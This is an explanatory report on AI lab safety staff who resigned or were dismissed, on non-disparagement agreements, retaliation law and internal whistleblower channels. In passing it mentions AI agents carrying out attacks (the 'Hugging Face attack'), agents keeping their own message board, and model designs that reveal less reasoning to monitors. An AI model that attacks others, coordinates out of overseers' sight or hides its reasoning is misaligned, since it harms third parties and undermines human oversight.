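Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and that an advertising business would reward OpenAI for influencing them in ways nobody yet understood. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values truly govern actions, but did not identify a decision he thought was wrong. Scripps News reported both departures and received no comment from OpenAI.

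Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention, and his announcement was viewed over 115 million times. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, his two employers over three years, was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

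But Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He worried about what it would do later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he had probably not written risk analyses that executives could override. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Anthropic had recently said that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

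Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's departure. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition, rather than any one company, for making every company invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

| Who left | What they objected to | Did they allege an override? |
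|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products coming before safety, and too little computing power for his team | No single analysis; he alleged a shortage of resources |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, September 2025 | Economic research turning into advocacy, according to colleagues | No; the complaint was closer to suppression |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | No; she objected to a business decision |
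| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The difficulty of acting on stated values | No |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | The industry's race and its secrecy | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to build self-improving AI | No; he said he had not seen safety compromised |

None of the six publicly described an executive receiving a specific negative analysis and going ahead anyway. The clearest account of that came anonymously from the two OpenAI employees who had e-mailed executives about monitoring. This may be partly because describing a test result and the executive's answer would probably disclose confidential information, unlike a general complaint that "the industry is moving too fast". So the lack of specific allegations in resignation letters is weak evidence that there were none to make.

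### What OpenAI charged for criticism

Until May 2024, criticising OpenAI after leaving could cost a former employee most of their savings. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. The units vested over time, which normally means employees keep what they have earned.

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, which included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose their vested units. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional share sales, which were their only practical way of turning the units into money.

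Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company in public or explaining his silence. Sayidali and colleagues write that he stood to lose nearly $2 million by refusing, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. Such agreements also mislead people who never sign one, because they can't tell whether a former employee is silent out of contentment or to protect their money.

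Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to cancel units. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

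In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Either term could violate a commission rule against impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This reply didn't fully address the complaint, because staff who were free to criticise the company in public could still believe they needed its permission to talk to a regulator.

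Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had also forbidden disparagement. He said Anthropic was removing the terms from its standard agreements, would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns, and would let anyone who had signed one say so.

Coxon's case shows how equity can discourage people from leaving even without an unusual contract. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He kept equity in OpenAI, but a warning that frightened investors would presumably have reduced its value. A researcher who gives up money to issue a warning shows that they believe it, though they may be mistaken.

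### What staff still cannot say

Former employees of a frontier developer can now usually criticise it, but they can't reveal its confidential information. For a risk analyst, that information includes nearly everything she produced or was told, such as test results, internal reports and the reasons executives gave for their decisions. The exact terms differ, but outsiders can't see how because companies seldom publish their employment contracts.

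Trade-secret law applies even to someone who has signed nothing. A company can ask a court to stop a disclosure and can claim damages for it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who reveals it in a court document filed under seal. The exception doesn't cover giving the secret to a reporter.

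A Securities and Exchange Commission rule overrides confidentiality agreements when someone contacts the commission about a possible securities violation, and it can apply before a company lists its shares. Since January 2026, California has also barred frontier AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

Suppose an analyst found that her company's monitoring missed a third of attacks, and the company launched anyway. After leaving, she could tell a reporter that she thought the launch was reckless, but adding the figure would probably break her confidentiality agreement. She could give the figure to the Securities and Exchange Commission if she reasonably believed the company had misled investors about its monitoring. If the company had misled nobody and broken no law, the federal exceptions might not apply, even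 if the model was dangerous.

If a company punishes an employee for dissenting, an arbitration clause she agreed to beforehand can require her to take the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper, but there is no jury and usually no public record, so the next dissenter doesn't learn how the company behaved. The clause doesn't stop her from going to a regulator. Congress has exempted some claims from these clauses, including claims of sexual harassment and assault, and retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the AI whistleblower bills now before Congress would also exempt retaliation claims by AI staff.

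California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher can leave one developer for another or for an outside evaluator. Benton went to METR, the organisation that analysed the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

### Staying and saying nothing

Silence is probably the most common response and the hardest to study. Coxon told Time magazine that his colleagues had "this atmosphere of almost resignation", accepting that the race was happening and concentrating on making their own work as safe as possible. Benton describes former colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building but thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

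That reasoning may be correct, since a researcher who quietly improves a monitor could do more good than one who writes an angry memo. But the reasoning is also convenient for people who enjoy their work and are very well paid. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says he made this mistake himself. He recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

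People outside the companies also face pressure to keep quiet. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that funders, shared offices and mentoring schemes in AI safety reward good relations with the developers, so junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies they may want to join. Much of his evidence is what he has seen and heard in that community, and he grants that a mix of cooperation and outside pressure would be best.

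Staff can also stay and criticise their company publicly. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. He also said he believed the company was trying its best. He remained in his job, though his position as head of alignment science may have protected him.

### Do departures inform the public or remove the critics?

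Hirschman's book began with the question of why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their business. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, leaving the railways with those who complained least. If the most worried researchers leave an AI company, the staff who remain may likewise be those least likely to object.

Alexander (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy that includes urging safety-minded staff to quit. He would prefer a global pause in AI development but wants a fallback in case governments don't agree to one. In the fallback, the most careful companies use a lead of perhaps a few months over the rest to do safety research before anyone builds superintelligence. They can do this only if they still employ good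 safety researchers and leaders who listen to them.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi replies that people shouldn't help build something that might kill everyone without a very good reason, and that resigning loudly is clearly an effective way to raise the alarm. He accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and much of the remaining hope lies in the fallback. But he doubts that a few more resignations would damage the fallback, and thinks they might help it. Much of the dispute depends on how well the fallback would work. Alexander gives a really good version more than a 90% chance of success, while Zvi thinks the companies would very likely carry it out badly.

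Bengio goes further and asks researchers to leave. He concedes that staff inside a company have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes takes second place to making the next model easier to ship. He also has a stake in their decision, since he is inviting them to join LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

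Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that leaving can have an effect. Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI reached agreements with four evaluators in November.

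It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the companies and Congress, more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, and Amodei may have been planning his essay for some time. Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing and the size of the audience more than the content. It also did little to weaken the industry's internal oversight, because he built models rather than reviewing their safety.

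Losing an internal critic does more harm when fewer remain. If a company has five critics, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing and reporting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. It falls to 76% if one critic leaves, but when the last critic leaves, it falls from 30% to zero. The public usually learns most from the first resignation and less from each later one that repeats the same warning. An early departure from a large team may therefore do more good than harm, while a wave of departures from a small team could do the opposite. Critics also influence one another, so a single resignation might silence the others or encourage them to speak.

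Safety staff who stay after being overruled may still be ignored. Hirschman described American officials who privately doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. He thought they gave up much of their influence by never seriously threatening to resign. An AI safety researcher who objects to every launch and never leaves could end up in the same position. She would have more influence if she told executives in advance which decision would make her resign, provided they believed her and wanted to keep her.

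## When a dissenter is dismissed, how can anyone tell whether it was retaliation?

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers who had all publicly voiced alarm about the course of AI development. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext. Both sides could be partly right, since someone who criticises executives may also break a rule, and the executives may welcome the grounds for dismissal.

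Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason or none, so a dismissal can be harsh or mistaken without being unlawful. Whether it was retaliation depends on why the employer acted, and the people who know the reason have a stake in how they describe it.

### What the three had been working on

All three wanted to preserve monitorability, the extent to which people can follow what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should protect this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

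In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for the companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

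Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

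None of the three had hidden their opinions. Wang had signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Zvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about setting off a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

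OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the team suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the messages the researchers had exchanged with him on Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, according to a post by Korbak cited in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

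The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI didn't name them, but one of the Journal's reporters did.

In an open letter to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October, the researchers denied being The Information's source and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitorability and was completing contracts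 with outside assessors. But it stood by the dismissals and said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe that breach.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. Anthropic recently gave METR's staff access much like its own employees have, but still told employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. If even a company that welcomes outside evaluators keeps this subject from them, OpenAI's wish to protect it was hardly a pretext. That doesn't show whether any of the three leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter.

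### Two accounts of each dismissal

| | The researcher's account | OpenAI's public position | What neither side has documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | In the exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He never shared its intellectual property | He broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI did not dismiss him for raising concerns | What he allegedly shared, and the terms on which OpenAI let him talk to Greenblatt |
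| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job | The same. Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals | Which messages broke which rule |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail. She had once needed the access for work, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | The same. OpenAI had no problem with the access itself | What OpenAI did object to, her request to remove the access, and her report of the mistake |

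OpenAI told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI publicly accuses them of "mishandling" it, which could mean discussing it through an unapproved app with someone OpenAI had allowed to see it, or something much worse. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. If they did, their denial is either mistaken or a lie.

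The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because if nobody can recover them, neither Korbak nor OpenAI can show whether they were harmless. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many people with nothing to hide use it. Wang's case should be easier to check, because a mail server normally logs who opens which message and a request to an IT department usually leaves a record.

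### Congress and California

On 1 October, Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand answers. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent a letter asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

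OpenAI isn't publicly known to have answered by the 13 November deadline or since. Members of Congress can't compel an answer by letter, although a committee can issue a subpoena.

No lawsuit or complaint by the three researchers is publicly known. They could be negotiating, or they could have filed a confidential complaint with a regulator or decided that a case would cost too much.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attacks by its agents, not over the dismissals. He alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and accuses the company of obstructing his inquiries, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it will keep working constructively with his office. Korbak and Balesni helped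 investigate the Hugging Face attack, so either side might call them as witnesses, and the case could produce evidence about the dismissals.

### How courts infer a motive

Executives rarely write down that they are dismissing someone for complaining, so judges and juries infer the motive mainly from the timing, what the decision-makers knew, whether their explanation changed, and how they treated other employees who did similar things.

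A dismissal soon after a complaint suggests that the complaint caused it. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that the gap must be very short, and that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection. It added that an employer's going ahead with something it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. In OpenAI's case, the dates fit either explanation. METR published its report on 26 August, The Information published its article on 1 September, and OpenAI dismissed the researchers about a month later.

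In a post included in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Balesni describes an objection he raised even closer to his dismissal. That week, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in their access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's. But OpenAI's investigators had examined the phones a week before the dismissals, so this objection probably didn't start the process.

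A manager who didn't know about a complaint can't have punished someone for it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the manager didn't know, because Balesni had put his case to the chief scientist's chat channel. But no one has said publicly who decided to dismiss him, or who chose which staff the investigators would question. The choice of staff matters because the Supreme Court held in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) that a company can be liable if a biased supervisor sets out to get someone dismissed and succeeds through a manager who doesn't share that bias.

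OpenAI's earlier treatment of Korbak and Balesni also counts in its favour. It hired them after they had become known for their work on monitorability, and let them criticise the company for months. An employer who wanted to avoid such people would not have recruited them. The researchers could reply that OpenAI became less willing to tolerate their views once a less monitorable design promised a commercial advantage.

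If an employer keeps changing its explanation, a jury may suspect that none of the versions is true. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), jurors can infer an unlawful motive from a false explanation, but they don't have to. OpenAI has said from the start that the issue was sensitive information, but the details have changed. Balesni and Korbak say their managers cited outside contacts and disappearing messages, while OpenAI later referred to another breach that it wouldn't describe. It reportedly told Wang that she had accessed the e-mail too often, then told the Journal that the access wasn't the problem.

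OpenAI gave the three employees different reasons even though it dismissed them at the same moment, which Wiblin finds suspicious but which is only weak evidence of a pretext. People who did different things should get different reasons, and simultaneous meetings stop the first person dismissed from warning the others. It is harder to explain why OpenAI gave them nothing in writing. The company says it keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason not to tell the public, but writing to the three directly, as Balesni has invited it to do, wouldn't violate their privacy. The most likely reason is that lawyers dislike creating documents that an opponent could use in court.

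The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated comparable staff. Its investigators also questioned other people. If some of them had also used disappearing messages to talk to outside researchers, and OpenAI only warned them, it would have to explain the difference in treatment. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so its records should contain examples of such leniency.

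That all three were outspoken is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem, because even a fair inquiry into leaks to safety organisations would mostly find people who care a lot about safety. Suppose ten employees were in regular contact with outside safety researchers, and eight of them had criticised the company. If investigators picked three of the ten at random, there would be a 47% chance that all three were critics.

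OpenAI had also begun to tighten its security. In August, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding the recorder that the company had found in a conference room. The company may have started enforcing rules that everyone had been ignoring. If so, the researchers could have followed the norms of the time, as they say, and still have broken written policies, as OpenAI says. Dismissing them without a warning would be unfair, but it would be retaliation only if OpenAI had enforced the rules against its critics and not against others.

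### Two tests of causation

Even a court that knew exactly why an employer dismissed someone would need a rule for mixed motives. Suppose an analyst broke a confidentiality rule and also annoyed her managers by objecting to a launch, and both came up when they decided to dismiss her.

Under the but-for test, a dismissed analyst must prove that, more likely than not, she would have kept her job if she had never objected. The objection needn't be the only cause. She meets the test if she broke a rule that would normally have earned her a warning, but managers dismissed her because she had also objected. The company has to state a lawful reason for the dismissal but doesn't have to prove it. She must then show that the reason was a pretext, and many courts will side with a company that honestly believed its reason, even if it was mistaken.

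Under the contributing-factor test, a dismissed analyst only has to prove that her objection more likely than not played some part in the decision. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Federal discrimination law applies the but-for test to retaliation claims, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California's general whistleblower law apply the contributing-factor test.

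In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court considered how the contributing-factor test applied to a dissenting analyst. Trevor Murray, who wrote research reports at the bank UBS, said that two leaders of a trading desk had pressed him to skew his reports in favour of their business. UBS dismissed him in 2012, after he had told his supervisor about the pressure, and said it was cutting jobs to save money. The court ruled unanimously that Murray did not have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate, only that his complaint contributed to his dismissal.

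He still lost his verdict in 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, when an appeals court ordered a new trial. It did so because the judge had let jurors count anything that tended to affect the decision to dismiss him, while the appeals court thought they had to find that his report actually contributed to it.

To see how much the choice of test can matter, suppose the analyst has shown that her objection played some part in her dismissal. The jury must then consider how likely it is that the company would have dismissed her even if she hadn't objected. Courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing", but 75% will do as an illustration.

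| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | Under the but-for test | Under the contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | The company wins | She wins |
| 90% | The company wins | The company wins |

The tests give different results only in the middle row, but many real disputes fall there because the worker broke a rule, the managers resented her, and nobody can be sure which mattered more.

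### Applying the tests to OpenAI

Either test would matter only if the researchers had made a protected disclosure, a report that the law protects from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and what the reporter believed. Arguing in a staff chat that a model's design is dangerous may not qualify, but we will assume here that it does.

Under the but-for test, Balesni would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI would probably have kept him, despite his use of Signal and his conversations with Greenblatt, if he had never campaigned for monitorability. He could point to OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, to any colleagues who did the same without penalty, and to the lack of written reasons. OpenAI could point to the leak, the unapproved app and whatever else its investigators found. It wouldn't have to prove that he was the leaker if its managers honestly thought he had broken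 the rules and dismissed him for that, so Greenblatt's denial matters less than it seems to.

The contributing-factor test would suit Balesni much better. He says OpenAI told him in a call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. If the law protected those conversations, this would be close to an admission that they contributed to his dismissal. However, he is the only public source for what OpenAI told him, and a manager might remember saying that he had shared too much, which is a different complaint.

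OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It could probably meet that standard if the undisclosed breach was serious, its investigators recorded it at the time, and the company had dismissed others for similar conduct. It would have much more trouble if the file mainly showed that he had talked to an approved person and that the messages had since vanished.

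The same analysis would be simpler for Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, because the dispute is about the channel he used. For Wang, it would depend on what OpenAI thinks she did besides opening the mailbox. A jury might reach different conclusions about the three, though most public discussion treats their dismissals as a single event.

### Three other dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had earlier warned the board about weak security. Early reports, such as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, didn't specify what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, after removing anything he considered sensitive. OpenAI also objected to his talking to a think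 tank and privately messaging a friend that such AI would probably become a government project. He said these conversations were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner claims OpenAI told him that his security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. If so, he would not have been fired without the memo, even if he also broke a rule. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing. He isn't publicly known to have sued, so nobody has tested either account under oath. His case is awkward for both sides in the 2026 dispute. OpenAI's explanation resembles the one it gave for firing him, but his firing also gave staff reason to know that informal talks with outsiders could get them fired.

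Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't good enough, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She says the allegation is absolutely false, and OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She is not publicly known to have sued.

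Her case differs from the others because the alleged misconduct had nothing to do with her dissent. A company has to investigate a discrimination complaint even if the person accused has criticised a product. An outsider would want to know whether the colleague complained before or after she opposed adult mode, and whether OpenAI usually dismisses executives over such findings.

Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him that September, days after his most detailed safety complaints, which included a warning that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He says Figure told him that its business direction had changed. After he sued, the company said publicly that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

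If Gruendel has reported Figure's original explanation correctly, Figure's change of explanation helps his case, because a company that dismisses someone for poor work normally says so at the time. The change isn't conclusive, since managers sometimes give a vague reason to spare a person's feelings. Old performance reviews would help settle the matter. Lawyers can demand them in a lawsuit, whereas Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister have only been able to argue through the press. No court is publicly known to have ruled on Gruendel's claim.

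### The chilling effect

Even a fully justified dismissal can frighten other staff into silence, because they don't know what the investigators found and react to what they believe happened. Suppose an analyst has $1 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI dismissed her. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the company was retaliating against the three researchers, and that if it was, an objection of her own would carry a 10% risk of dismissal. Until something changes her mind, each objection has an expected cost to her of $40,000, even if OpenAI did nothing wrong.

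An analyst would probably still speak up about a danger that might kill people, but she is more likely to keep quiet about an odd result that may mean nothing. Yet small observations, like the agents' message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May, can matter most while there is time to act on them.

A vague reason for a dismissal also does more damage than a specific one. If OpenAI had said, "He sent the design of an unreleased model to someone outside the company," other employees would know what to avoid. They know only that three colleagues mishandled sensitive information and that the case involved outside researchers, so a cautious employee will avoid all outside researchers, even those she is allowed to talk to. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

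Some fear is useful to the company and arguably to the public, since OpenAI should want employees to be afraid of leaking secrets that a hostile government could exploit. Fear does harm when it deters people who never intended to leak anything.

The evidence that staff have gone quiet is weak. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He hears from them directly, but he also has an interest in making that claim. When Zvi wrote about the dismissals, he noted that OpenAI's current employees had not commented, which could reflect fear, legal advice or agreement with the company. But more than two dozen people discussed their companies' safety debates with Axios for its November article. The dismissals didn't silence everyone, although they may have made talking anonymously to reporters more attractive than signing objections at work.

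OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing how many concerns employees raised, and how many of those they signed, in the months before and after October. An anonymous survey would help, because complaints could also fall if the company had fixed some problems.

Zvi argues that statements of support for open debate are worth little, because OpenAI would issue them whether or not it meant them. He thinks staff will believe only signals that are hard to fake, such as people working closely with outside auditors and not suffering for it. OpenAI could also ask an independent lawyer to read the investigation file and report whether it justified each dismissal, without publishing the secrets in it. It commissioned such a review after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. A summary by a lawyer OpenAI chose and paid wouldn't convince everyone, but it would give the remaining staff more evidence than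 they have now.

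## How can a dissenter reach someone above the person who overruled them?

When an executive rejects an analyst's warning, the analyst needs to reach someone who can reverse the decision. She can use an internal channel for raising concerns outside the ordinary chain of command. She may also be able to talk to an outside evaluator, regulator or lawyer. The routes that are safest for her are mostly the least likely to stop a launch.

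### What the companies promise

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can raise concerns with a manager, the human resources, Legal or Compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. Compliance runs the hotline and can exchange messages with a reporter without learning their name.

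OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", and handles the two differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of the company's AI policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally sends an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, such as inadequate monitoring, Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is already happening, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It sets no deadline but promises to say when the review is over.

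If the two employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring had used this channel, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made an informed decision. The executives had read the warning and presumably had authority over the tests, so Compliance could have closed the case without asking whether the monitoring was good enough.

OpenAI has reason to design the channel this way, because a compliance officer can't settle a technical dispute, and if a hotline could reopen every unpopular decision, the people handling its reports would soon be making management's decisions. But the channel mostly helps an analyst whose warning never reached the right person, as happened with the agents' message board in May. It helps much less if the right person heard the warning and overruled her. She has a stronger case if she can show an intentional breach of OpenAI's safety policies, because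 that counts as misconduct.

Anthropic has published a narrower whistleblowing policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its policies on lawbreaking and other misconduct are unpublished, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI workers and campaigns for companies to publish such policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

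Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep most of their rules private. Outsiders know about them largely from codes of conduct and from the companies' answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers. xAI didn't answer the latest survey, but it had earlier told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

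| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Only the part on its safety framework | Only Google's code of conduct | Only the code of conduct and harassment policy | No |
| Who may use it? | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Staff and directors, and apparently research partners | Staff and extended workforce | Unpublished | Employees |
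| What does it cover? | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the code; the rest is unpublished | Breaches of the code; a protocol on AI risk was in development in mid-2026 | Unpublished |
| Can reports be anonymous? | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's system | Unpublished | Yes, under the planned protocol | Unpublished |
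| Who investigates? | Compliance, Employee Relations or security staff; Compliance and experts review safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports; the president receives those about the officer | Unpublished | AI-risk reports will go to a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Unpublished |
| Does it reach the board? | Sometimes, at the reviewers' discretion | No separate channel for complaints about executives | Separate channel for complaints about executives; details unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
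| What feedback does it promise? | Update within 30 days for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends | No deadline | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| How does it handle retaliation? | Bans it; offenders may lose their jobs | Bans it and lists examples | Bans it | Bans it | Says it bans it; text unpublished |

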